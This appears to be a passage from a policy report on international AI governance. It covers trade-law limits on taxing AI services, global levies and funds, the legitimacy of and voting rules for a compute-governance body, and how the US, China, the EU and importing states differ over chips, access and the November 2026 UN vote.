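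About 80 WTO members settled the text of an agreement on electronic commerce in 2024. It would ban duties on electronic transmissions among its parties but let them charge internal taxes. The United States did not endorse it, and adding it to the WTO's rules requires the consent of all members, which India and others have withheld.

The WTO's agreement on services already limits how a country may tax or regulate AI companies. In sectors that a member has opened to foreign competition, it must generally treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own. American officials have long argued that digital services taxes break this rule because the companies that meet their revenue thresholds are mostly American. But members wrote most of their commitments in the 1990s, so lawyers can dispute which commitments cover a language model.

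Trade law could also limit attempts to use market access as leverage. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, Emmanuel Macron said that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market, allAfrica reported. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. A country that wanted to go further and inspect a model's code might have given up that right in a trade agreement. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, bars governments from demanding source code or algorithms as a condition of sale, with an exception for specific investigations.

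### Who has the authority to act

National parliaments can tax AI companies today, within the limits of their countries' treaties, but no international body can. The UN General Assembly can set up a fund that relies on voluntary contributions.

| Proposal | Who could adopt it now | What would need a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Global fund | The General Assembly, with voluntary contributions | Compulsory contributions from companies |
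| Tax on local AI sales | A national parliament | Changes to any tax treaty that blocks it |
| Minimum tax of 15% | A national parliament, under the OECD's model rules | None for the basic tax |
| Reallocation of large companies' profits | Nobody | The OECD's unfinished convention |
| Wider rights to tax foreign services | Two states, by amending their own treaty | The UN protocol, to change many treaties together |
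| Windfall Clause | A company and its shareholders | A version that binds every developer worldwide |
| Customs duty on AI services | A national government, if it has not promised otherwise | A common rule for all WTO members |

The proposals that states can adopt now are either voluntary or national. This helps explain why Camelli and de Mooij rely on a voluntary fund or credit scheme, even though their suggested UN roadmap has a pillar called "Distributing AI rewards". A compulsory global levy would need a treaty and then a law in each country where companies would pay it. Since most of the large developers are American, a levy that Congress had not approved would raise very little unless other countries collected it on sales within their borders.

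### Who would bear the cost of a levy

A tax on revenue also falls on companies that are not yet profitable. The 1% levy would have increased Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter by 30%. Such a tax might reduce investment in AI, and it would probably hurt small developers more than large ones. A tax on profit avoids this, but it raises nothing while companies reinvest everything they earn, and companies can shift profits to countries with low tax rates. A revenue tax may be the better compromise if the rate stays low and small companies get a high exemption.

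Companies may also pass the tax on to their customers. After Britain introduced its digital services tax, Google added 2% to the price of advertisements shown there, and Amazon raised its fees for sellers by a similar amount. If Anthropic passed on all of a 3% tax, customers in the state with 2% of sales would pay the $10.2 million. The government would still collect the money, much as it does with VAT, but none of it would come from the developer's income.

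Passing a global levy on to customers has a different effect, because the fund may spend the money in other countries. Customers in that state would pay $3.4 million more, so the state would lose money overall if it received $1.7 million from the fund. The poor country with 0.01% of sales would pay $17,000 and receive $1.7 million. The levy could therefore help the poorest countries even if AI companies passed on the full cost. Competition, particularly from open models, would limit how much they passed on.

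### Whether a fund would spend the money well

A fund may spend its money slowly or give it to the wrong people. The Advisory Body found that existing UN funds had little expertise in AI and did not always pay anyone outside the UN system. The Secretary-General's report proposes independent experts to assess each project, public records of contributions and decisions, payments that depend on results, and a time limit on the fund. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), an Oxford study, looks for further lessons in other funds, such as the Adaptation Fund for climate projects and the Global Financing Facility for health.

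Payment by results works better for vaccines than for AI because a health worker can count vaccinated children, while a government can meet a target for a national AI strategy by hiring a consultant to write one. Better measures for AI would be how many people still use a service after a year, or whether a ministry can test a model in its country's language, though both take longer to check.

Donors and suppliers could also capture the fund. Donors would sit on its steering committee, and the report suggests that companies could offer services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and talent. If most of the grants then paid for American chips and cloud services, much of the money would return to the companies whose dominance the fund was meant to offset. The report also proposes seats for recipient countries, which would help, as would a rule that grants must not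 tie a country to one supplier.

### Retaliation by producing states

The threat of retaliation has already changed tax policy. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. India had abolished its 6% levy on online advertising that April. In August Trump threatened countries that kept digital taxes with higher tariffs and limits on exports of American technology and chips. For a state that imports nearly all its compute, the export limits could cost far more than $10 million a quarter.

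Retaliation is not certain, however. Britain kept its tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. A government can lower the risk by taxing domestic and foreign AI services at the same rate, as VAT does, which makes the tax harder to call discriminatory.

Countries that act together might be better protected from American retaliation, because punishing dozens of trading partners at once would also hurt American exporters and consumers. This is one attraction of the UN services protocol. But the OECD's members also acted together when they exempted American groups from much of the minimum tax, and Ganter's *Global tax rules at a turning point?* describes the taxation of global profits as still fiercely disputed at the UN's February 2026 session. A protocol without the United States could still let other countries tax AI sales within their borders. Whether they did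 would depend partly on how easily they could replace American chips and models.

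## Who would decide, and with what right

A body that set a compute threshold or a levy would sometimes make rules for states that had voted against them or had no vote. It could compel those states only if its members were willing to cut off chips or trade. Otherwise it would depend on states accepting its right to decide, which political theorists call legitimacy.

### What makes an international body legitimate

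Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule, which means the right to make rules and to penalize breaking them or reward following them. If a body has that right, its members have a reason to follow a rule because the body made it, even if they dislike the rule. Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and no common institution would be created if everyone insisted on a perfectly just one.

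Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent, the simplest test of legitimacy, for two reasons. A dictatorship cannot pass on legitimacy it lacks, and a weak democracy's consent may not be free. For example, a small country that would suffer badly outside the World Trade Organization has little choice about joining. The second reason matters a lot for compute because Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would withhold chips from states outside the regime, and Scher and colleagues expect members of their treaty to do the same. Importing states would therefore sign under pressure, so even a long list of signatures would be weaker evidence of legitimacy than it seemed.

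Buchanan and Keohane propose several conditions instead, and an institution's claim gets stronger as it meets more of them:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it.
- It does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- No feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits.
- It keeps to its own procedures and goals.
- Outsiders can get the information they need to check its work and challenge its aims.

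Accountability alone is not enough, because an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. By one account, the World Bank has traditionally answered to its biggest donors. A global AI fund run mainly by its donors could have the same fault.

Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, offers a simpler pair of tests. A rule has input legitimacy if the people under it have a fair say in it, and output legitimacy if it solves a problem they share. Scharpf adds that a body needs more legitimacy the more its rules hurt the interests of those who must obey. Few importing states mind that the G7 designed a voluntary reporting form without them. They would mind much more if the G7 decided which of their data centres could operate.

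Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argues that legitimacy also depends on the process that turns citizens' input into policy, including how open and accountable it is. The complaint that the UN's scientific panel has not published its members' interests is about this openness.

### Universal, regional, club and bilateral arrangements

| Form | Example | Who has a say | Results on compute |
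|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | UN Dialogue | Every government | Discussion, with no binding rules |
| Regional | Council of Europe convention | Its members and the outside states that helped to negotiate it | Binding once in force, but exempts most work before release |
| Club | G7, Pax Silica, WAICO | Members only | Reporting, supply chains and capacity-building |
| Bilateral | US–China talks | Two governments | No limits yet, but potentially the widest coverage |

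The UN offers the fairest say but has produced the fewest results. The Council of Europe's convention does fairly well on consent, because most of its signatories are democracies and many need their parliaments' approval to ratify. But someone in Kenya or Indonesia whose government uses a European AI system has no say in the convention. Buchanan and Keohane see this as a general weakness of democracies, whose governments answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect foreigners.

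Clubs have the same problem, including the larger ones. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares fifteen AI governance arrangements by how open their membership is and what they emphasise. The Western ones have narrow or moderately open membership and focus on rights and safety. WAICO aims to combine broad membership with a focus on development, but it has 38 founders so far, so four fifths of the UN's members are still outside it.

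A deal between the United States and China would give the other 191 UN members no say. It could also restrain the largest developers faster than any other arrangement, so the two tests conflict most here.

### The case for including every state

In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence looked at seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. They were the OECD and G20 principles, the group drafting the Council of Europe's convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 were party to none of them.

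| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

The count leaves out regional initiatives and does not treat a country as a participant merely because the EU or the African Union took part. It also predates WAICO and Pax Silica, which may have lowered the number. The Advisory Body found that seven countries were party to all the initiatives it counted, but that figure means little because the seven are the members of the G7, and no other country could have joined a G7 statement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) repeats the finding as though only seven countries had participated at all, when 75 had joined at least one initiative.

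The Advisory Body drew two arguments from the gap. The first was that fairness requires giving people a say in how governments manage a technology that affects them, yet the excluded regions' priorities, such as access to computing power, rarely reached the agenda. The second was that rules are less effective when some countries are left out, because developers can move to a state outside them and an incident may involve several countries at once. It accepted that selective groups were "understandable" at an early stage, when governments were still experimenting, but thought universal membership would matter more as the rules matured.

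According to Oweke, many developing countries prefer the UN, even though they know its weaknesses, because they have spent years trying to correct tax and debt rules that others wrote and would rather help write the rules on AI than try to change them later. If the UN fails, he expects exclusive clubs to take over while more than eighty countries pursue AI strategies or laws that may not fit together.

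The first Dialogue drew more than twice as many countries as had joined any of the seven initiatives. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Guterres had promised every country "a seat at the table of AI", and that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States, which holds the most compute, therefore objects to the global governance that makes the UN attractive to most of its members.

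### Four objections and their answers

Any claim that the General Assembly speaks for humanity is open to fair criticism, because some governments do not represent their people and equal votes give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, as much weight as India. The alternatives have problems too. A bilateral deal with China would also include an undemocratic government, and a club of democracies would leave out China's 15% of compute.

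Defenders of universal consent add that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. They also think that weak states have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution, where the weak are in the majority, than from those states acting alone. The second point supports the case for a universal body, provided that it does not require unanimity.

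A more practical worry is that consensus produces empty texts. Scharpf notes that the more players can block a decision, the less a government can do. The Dialogue's four areas of agreement fit this pattern, since hardly anyone could oppose them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reports that in talks on military AI, states' willingness to accept even non-binding commitments tended to fall as their ability to deploy the weapons rose.

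Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the Advisory Body, also gives the best answer. Human rights law began with undemanding commitments that many states accepted, and it became stronger over the twentieth century. The same could happen with duties to report incidents or large data centres. This approach is much less promising for a compute threshold, which goes out of date too quickly.

Nabil (2023), in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, objects that a single AI agency would have too much to do, because autonomous weapons, facial recognition and economic development raise different problems and need different institutions, and states disagree about which dangers to address first. Nabil, who works at an American think tank, would add AI projects to existing UN agencies and leave shared research centres to like-minded countries. He also argues that inspections like those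 of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work poorly for AI because its limiting inputs are mainly digital: data, algorithms and expertise.

The last claim looks weak now that frontier developers spend billions on chips. The broader objection has force against an agency for all of AI, but less against a body that only kept a register of large data centres. Such a body would have a narrower job than many existing UN agencies. States could negotiate its rules as one protocol to a framework convention and leave weapons and human rights to other forums.

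Finally, a US–China deal could cover about 90% of measured compute with two signatures, while a universal treaty would need many more to cover the rest.

The other states' tenth of compute could matter sooner than it seems. If they pooled it, the United States would still have 7.5 times as much. But the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, so in a little over a year they could train a model that takes an American developer 7.5 times as much compute today. Few states would pool everything, but a company that wanted to escape the limits could rent some of their compute. A bilateral deal would also need Dutch lithography companies and Taiwanese chipmakers to follow its rules, though neither government would have signed it.

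To ease the conflict, Scharpf suggests that when the members of a large union cannot all agree, some of them can adopt rules that apply only to themselves. By that standard, a US–China pact that limited only American and Chinese developers would raise few problems of legitimacy. Legitimacy would become a problem if the two countries imposed the pact on others, for instance through an export ban or the attacks on non-members' facilities that Scher and colleagues' draft allows.

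### One state, one vote or votes by compute

Voting rules determine how much influence a seat gives its holder. The figures below use early 2025 shares of known supercomputing power: 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for all other states.

If each of 193 states has one vote, a two-thirds majority takes 129 votes. The bloc of 134 developing countries for which Oweke once negotiated could supply them. The two countries with 90% of the compute would have 1% of the votes, so they would be unlikely to join a body that could bind them this way. Outvoting them would not settle the dispute because, according to Scharpf, people accept defeat by a majority when they see themselves as part of one political community, and no such community exists among the world's states.

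Votes in proportion to compute have the opposite fault. The United States would pass a two-thirds rule by itself, and every other vote would be worthless. Raising the threshold changes this. A state can block a decision if its share is larger than 100% minus the threshold:

| Share of compute that must be in favour | United States | China | The other 191 states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | Passes or blocks alone | Cannot block | Cannot block |
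| 80% | Can block | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| 86% | Can block | Can block | Cannot block |
| 91% | Can block | Can block | Can block |

Vote share is therefore a poor measure of power. If a decision requires 80% of the votes, the United States needs the support of either China or the other states voting as a bloc. China and the bloc then have equal power, even though China has 50% more votes. If a decision requires 86%, the bloc's support never changes the outcome, so its 10% of the votes gives it no power.

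The same effect exists at the International Monetary Fund. Its Board of Governors usually decides by a simple majority of weighted votes but needs 85% for some important issues, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025). The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, just enough to block those decisions on its own.

A compromise would require the support of both two-thirds of states and states holding 80% of the compute. Any 65 states could block a proposal, as could the United States alone. China could not, and would be unlikely to accept a rule that gave only its rival a veto. Raising the compute threshold to 86% would give China a veto too. Importing states could stop the two producers from writing rules for everyone, but only by acting together.

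The choice of data would decide who held a veto. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate gives the United States 72% of AI compute, China about 10% and other states about 18%. With those shares and an 86% threshold, China would lose its veto and the other states together would gain one. Negotiators would therefore argue over how to measure compute and which state to credit with it. Allocating votes by compute would also reward states for building more of it, when the treaty was meant to limit it. Fixing the shares at signature would remove that incentive, but the votes would soon be out of date.

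Giving the decision to the Security Council would avoid the need to measure anything. A binding decision needs nine of its 15 members in favour and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The veto protects the two main producers, the United States and China. But Russia, Britain and France also have one despite having little compute, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry, do not. Buchanan and Keohane argue that it counts against the Council's legitimacy if its procedures make it unable to achieve its stated aim of stopping mass violations of human rights. A compute regime that could never act against a permanent member would face the same criticism.

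### What a veto does when nobody agrees

The effect of a veto depends on what happens if a proposal fails. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines this for AI chips with a built-in security processor that enforces agreed rules. A group of major states would have to sign every change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, to make sure everyone installed the next set.

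If all the signatories must agree, nobody can use the system against a rival. But then a new restriction can be no stricter than the state most willing to take risks will accept. Supermajority voting would avoid this, but a group of states could then target another, for example by slowing down a type of chip that it used more than they did. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. A bloc of smaller states could share one by acting as a single signatory.

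If the rules expired before the signatories had agreed on new ones, the chips would lock. Any signatory could then demand concessions from the others by refusing to agree. Aarne and Petrie mainly propose letting some fraction of the signatories, such as a majority, extend the old rules. They also consider keeping the lock, at least for chips used in research, because frontier development would then continue only with the consent of all the major parties.

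Even without special chips, states would face the same choice between allowing training until they agree to limit it and banning large runs until they approve them. A veto would protect whoever wants to keep training in the first case and whoever wants to stop in the second. Producing states are likely to demand the first rule, because a shared veto would give importing states real leverage over them only under the second.

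### Forethought's shareholder model

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes tying votes to money. A group of countries would build AGI together and stop training frontier models elsewhere. Forethought uses AGI to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation whose members invested in it and shared its ownership.

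| Shareholders | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders: Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea | 15% in total |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10%, half split equally and half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

Only countries would vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with more than half the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or declaring that a country is not in good standing, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision, even with less than a tenth of the votes between them.

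Under the founders' rule, the other founders could become the only check on the United States. Companies may buy some of the 23% but get no votes for it. If they bought all of it, and the two-thirds requirement counted only voting shares, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is enough to meet the requirement alone.

Forethought proposes safeguards in addition to votes. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would take two thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds, although the US might be able to disable switches on its own soil.

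Most countries would get money but little influence. To be in good standing, a country must not attack members or train very large models without permission. In return it would receive some profits, access to certain models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit only of membership. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would receive only about 1% of the equity through good standing, while a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. China could join later but would not be a founder. Taiwan, which makes nearly all the chips, would not be a founder either, because leaving it out might make it easier for China to join.

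Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that a US-led coalition may be the only feasible way to put any foreign check on American control of AGI. It thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate but harder to achieve, more generous to authoritarian states and open to deadlock in the Security Council.

This defence could work by Buchanan and Keohane's standard only if no feasible alternative were much better. Forethought presents the plan as tentative work in progress. The defence is a stronger argument for limiting what the United States does with its own AI than for telling other countries what they may build.

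### Decisions that companies make

Votes among governments would not cover every important decision about AI. Natorski finds that states still have the final say in multilateral talks, no matter how many companies and campaigners attend. Chesterman agrees that states keep considerable power, but points out that private firms decide what to build, how fast to build it, what safeguards to include and when to release it. He objects when people propose what "we" should do about AI without saying who would have a reason to do it.

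In the Global Digital Compact, states committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. States can go further. American export controls have limited who can buy advanced chips, and in January 2025 the United States also adopted controls on the weights of some advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the wider rule that contained the weight controls and moved to rescind it. A compute body would therefore need each producing state to keep its own law in force after a change of government, in addition to its members' votes.

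### Symbolic inclusion in Geneva

A seat may bring little influence even where every state has one. Hickock, Kakkar and colleagues said in a consultation before the first Dialogue that the Dialogue was well placed to move beyond symbolic participation. The day after it ended, 180 people, including 70 from civil society and 19 from governments, met at the UN in Geneva to discuss how well it had done so.

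According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), discussion groups concluded that multilateral AI governance had not yet moved "from symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for the communities that AI affects. They asked for clearer procedures and selection criteria, and for safety expertise outside the West. They called money the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide. The meeting was small, and its attendees were probably more critical than most delegates. Another session gave a practical reason, beyond fairness, to listen to excluded countries: people can bypass a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data, and standard tests do not measure this.

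In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) give the organisers some credit for broad participation. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. But officials, executives and campaigners do not become equally powerful by attending the same meeting. Aneja and Gupta also think a serious multilateral process cannot ignore that the United States largely stayed away. They want regional meetings with the money and authority to set part of the agenda, and a formal route for evidence from affected communities.

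One proposal, the Citizens' Track, would support hundreds of community assemblies around the world and connect them to the next Dialogue. Geneva Graduate Institute's *The design of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) similarly argues that changing how meetings work could remove the need to choose between the UN's universality and a club's efficiency. Better meetings could make an importing state's views harder to ignore, but they would not give it a vote on American or Chinese compute.

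Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing a procedure from national administrative law, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and gives reasons for its decision. The Dialogue's co-chairs could do something similar before May 2027 by publishing the main proposals they receive and explaining which ones they took up. This would not require a treaty or the consent of the United States or China.

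## Why producing and importing states have not agreed

Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 delegations talked about AI in the September 2026 debate, up from five four years earlier. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, concluded that AI governance must attend to developing countries' needs and prevent a new divide. Two months later, 57 countries voted against a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI. Most governments now care about the subject, but they want different things from an agreement, and the states with the most compute can get much of what they want without one.

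### What each group wants, fears and can offer

The United States wants other countries to adopt American AI but opposes giving an international body power over the companies that make it. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He urged governments to build "sovereign" AI on American technology instead, New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports. Some governments like this approach, and in June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement supporting pro-growth AI policy, according to Tanner and colleagues.

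American officials fear that rivals would shape any global rules. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration complained about "burdensome regulations" and about Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to physical infrastructure. He said the administration had not decided how far to cooperate.

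The Biden administration had already expressed reluctance about new UN bodies for AI in a confidential paper in 2024. A US-led resolution that year described AI governance as "an evolving area" that needed more discussion, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Biden administration's objections were milder, since it accepted the Global Digital Compact, which promised two new bodies, but a change of president may still affect the tone of American policy more than its substance.

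China wants the UN to have a central role. In 2024 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the organisation "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" and argued that the gap in AI technology between rich and poor countries was widening. In September 2026 he asked the Security Council to give development and security equal weight, according to China Radio International. China fears being excluded, above all from advanced chips, and it can offer open models that importing states can run themselves. It has given up little by supporting the UN so far, because no UN body can inspect a Chinese data centre. A proposal for inspections would test that support much better than a resolution on capacity-building.

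*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China also held an AI dialogue with the United States in September while courting other countries with open-source AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes a narrow deal between the two governments on AI incidents. The deal is the clearest recent sign that they can agree, though governments concede much less by reporting incidents than by limiting compute.

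The EU wants binding rules and fears that companies will write them. António Costa, the president of the European Council, told the General Assembly that a few global companies could not be left to regulate the industry and that the UN should have a "central role" in setting standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). At the Dialogue in July, the European Commission's Roberto Viola warned of a race to the bottom. The EU can offer access to a large market and experience in writing AI law. But its own example has become less persuasive because it has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

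The positions of chip-supplying states are harder to determine, because the best official evidence is what they have signed. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles. These choices suggest that they put their security ties and supply chains first, though they probably also want to keep selling to China where they can. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced chips but is not a UN member, so it would have no vote on a universal agreement on compute.

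States that host large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, are members too. They can offer land, energy and money, but they need a steady supply of American chips. They fear that a US government decision or a regional war could leave their expensive data centres idle.

Poorer importing states want money, skills, computing power and a share in writing the rules. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress. These states can offer votes, markets and local data, and they can refuse to shelter developers who want to escape a limit.

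| Group | Wants | Fears | Can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sales of American AI; freedom for its developers | Rules shaped by China; losing its lead | Chips, models, cloud services |
| China | A central role for the UN; access to chips | Exclusion by US-led groups | Open models, training, its own restraint |
| EU | Common rules and independent science | A race to the bottom; rules written by companies | A large market, legal experience, lithography |
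| Chip-supplying states | Secure supply chains and steady sales | Having to choose between customers | Control over parts that few others make |
| Data-centre hosts | Chips, investment, foreign customers | Lost licences; attacks on their sites | Energy, land, money, access for inspectors |
| Poorer importing states | Finance, skills, compute, a say in the rules | Dependence and lost income | Votes, markets, data, refusal to shelter evaders |

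In principle, importing states could accept inspections and support limits in return for chips and money, leaving producing states with fewer places to worry about. But the United States puts little value on their UN votes and can already trade chips for cooperation one country at a time. China values the votes more but has fewer advanced chips to offer.

### The November 2026 vote

In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes every member state, voted on a Russian draft about the UN's role in AI. The draft received 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

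Some Russian reports give 42 abstentions. These reports include *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the legal news agency РАПСИ, and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Both rely on Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, so they count as a single source. The UN's count is better to use, and the difference does not affect the result.

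The draft reviews the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue and affirms the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of non-military AI. РАПСИ reports that it also stresses technology transfer, linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and closing the digital divide, which are close to what many importing states want. These subjects do not include a limit on compute. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December, and the text would be nonbinding even if approved.

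| Delegation | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The draft favoured some technologies and approaches over others | Substance |
| Ireland, for the EU | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks | Procedure |
| United Kingdom | The vote showed that the text had no consensus | Procedure |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Its objections were mainly procedural | Procedure |
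| Russia, which proposed the draft | The text did not create duplicate processes | Procedure |
| Cuba | Developing countries need a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting its rules | Substance |
| Mexico, which voted in favour | States should respect the mandates the Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue | Procedure |
| Zambia, which abstained | Poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue | Money |

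Most of the opponents in the table objected to how the text came about. The EU's complaint was probably that Russia wanted to settle part of the outcome of the planned Global Digital Compact review before the review had started. The EU voted against the text even though it affirms a central role for the UN, which the EU also wants.

Chumakov doubts that procedure was the real reason. He told Sputnik that Western countries had used pretexts to delay decisions, especially on technology sharing and development aid. He also said Russia had removed the most contested passages after other states accused it of starting parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, and giving too much attention to open-source technology. The United States may have been referring to the last of these when it objected that the draft favoured particular technologies.

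He may be right about some delegations, because a procedural objection is a polite way to avoid saying no to poorer countries. But Western states have not rejected every text about capacity-building. In 2024 the Assembly adopted China's resolution on that subject without a vote and with American support. At least two things have changed since then, the American administration and the country sponsoring the text, and one vote is not enough to tell which mattered more. Some European governments might have opposed almost anything that Russia drafted.

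The American vote is also weak evidence about AI in particular. At the same meeting, the United States voted against a text on trade, which passed 134 to three, and said it could not support one on sand and dust storms. A day earlier, it opposed several texts on development and tax, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). The opposition of the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan is more informative because these governments usually support UN work on AI.

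The vote also did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. At least 55 of the 134 members of the bloc of developing countries did not support the draft. Paraguay voted against it and Zambia abstained. Zambia's reason deserves attention, because a government gains little from a resolution praising the Dialogue if it cannot afford to send experts there. Richer states could fund travel and staff for less than almost any other concession would cost them.

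### Losing access to a model

Two American decisions in 2026 showed importing states the risks of their dependence. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to withdraw them briefly. A foreign customer could have met every term of its contract and still lost the service.

The order applied to foreign access in general, so an alliance with the United States did not protect a country from it. It came four months after Kratsios urged other countries to build sovereign AI on American technology. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued in July that the embargo had badly damaged American hopes of exporting AI. A finance ministry choosing a system for the next ten years would reasonably ask whether a short interruption could be prolonged.

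The interruption gave importing states a reason to want common rules on when a producing state may cut off access. Guterres raised the issue at the Dialogue a few weeks later, calling for locked-in access for developing countries. But the interruption also made such rules less credible, because a producing state that had promised access could still suspend it for national security, and most governments would insist on keeping that right.

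Importing states can also respond without a treaty by downloading open models, including Chinese ones, which the producer cannot take back. Every interruption in American supply therefore makes Chinese models more attractive, even though China has made no binding promise to keep releasing them.

### Licences for chips used at a distance

The second decision affected the hosts of data centres. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

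From the American side, restricting remote access to chips makes sense, because a control on shipments does little if the customer can rent the same chips in another country over the internet. The effect could also be large. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

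For a host, the rule can turn a commercial decision into a diplomatic one. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s in use 70% of the time, and a Chinese company buys a third of that time. At $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, the company pays between $41 million and $82 million a year. If the site needs a licence and the United States refuses it, the host has to give up either that income or its supply of American chips. The chips for a site of this size cost $340 million at launch prices. Most hosts would drop the customer, and China might hold that decision against them even though they had no vote on the rule.

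Both cases also help explain why the United States is in no hurry to negotiate. A treaty that withheld chips from states outside it would give the United States a power it largely has already, and would add a council in which other states could object. The American position would be weaker if other suppliers could replace Nvidia's chips, but Huawei is still far from being able to do so.

China can instead conclude that if the controls get tighter whatever it does, accepting a limit would not obviously earn it more chips. American officials could reply that China has never offered a limit they could check. Each government is waiting for the other to make a concession first, and neither has much reason to do so.

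### Capacity-building or safety first

States also disagree with many other groups about what an agreement should do first. The consultations before the Dialogue began in January 2026 and included thematic and regional meetings, according to IT-Online (2026). In the written submissions, only governments ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

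The submissions vary more than the ranking shows. The Global South Alliance (2026), a coalition of civil society groups, wanted the Dialogue to agree on "red lines" for uses of AI that endanger human rights or democracy. Its members come from the regions whose governments most want capacity-building, so geography does not fully explain the differences. CCIA (2026), an American trade association for technology companies, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". An importing government already worried about the power of foreign companies would probably find this hard to accept.

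One explanation is that the groups have different responsibilities. Ministers have to find computers for universities or nurses for clinics, and voters will notice if they fail. Campaigners and researchers don't manage public budgets, so they can concentrate on what might go wrong.

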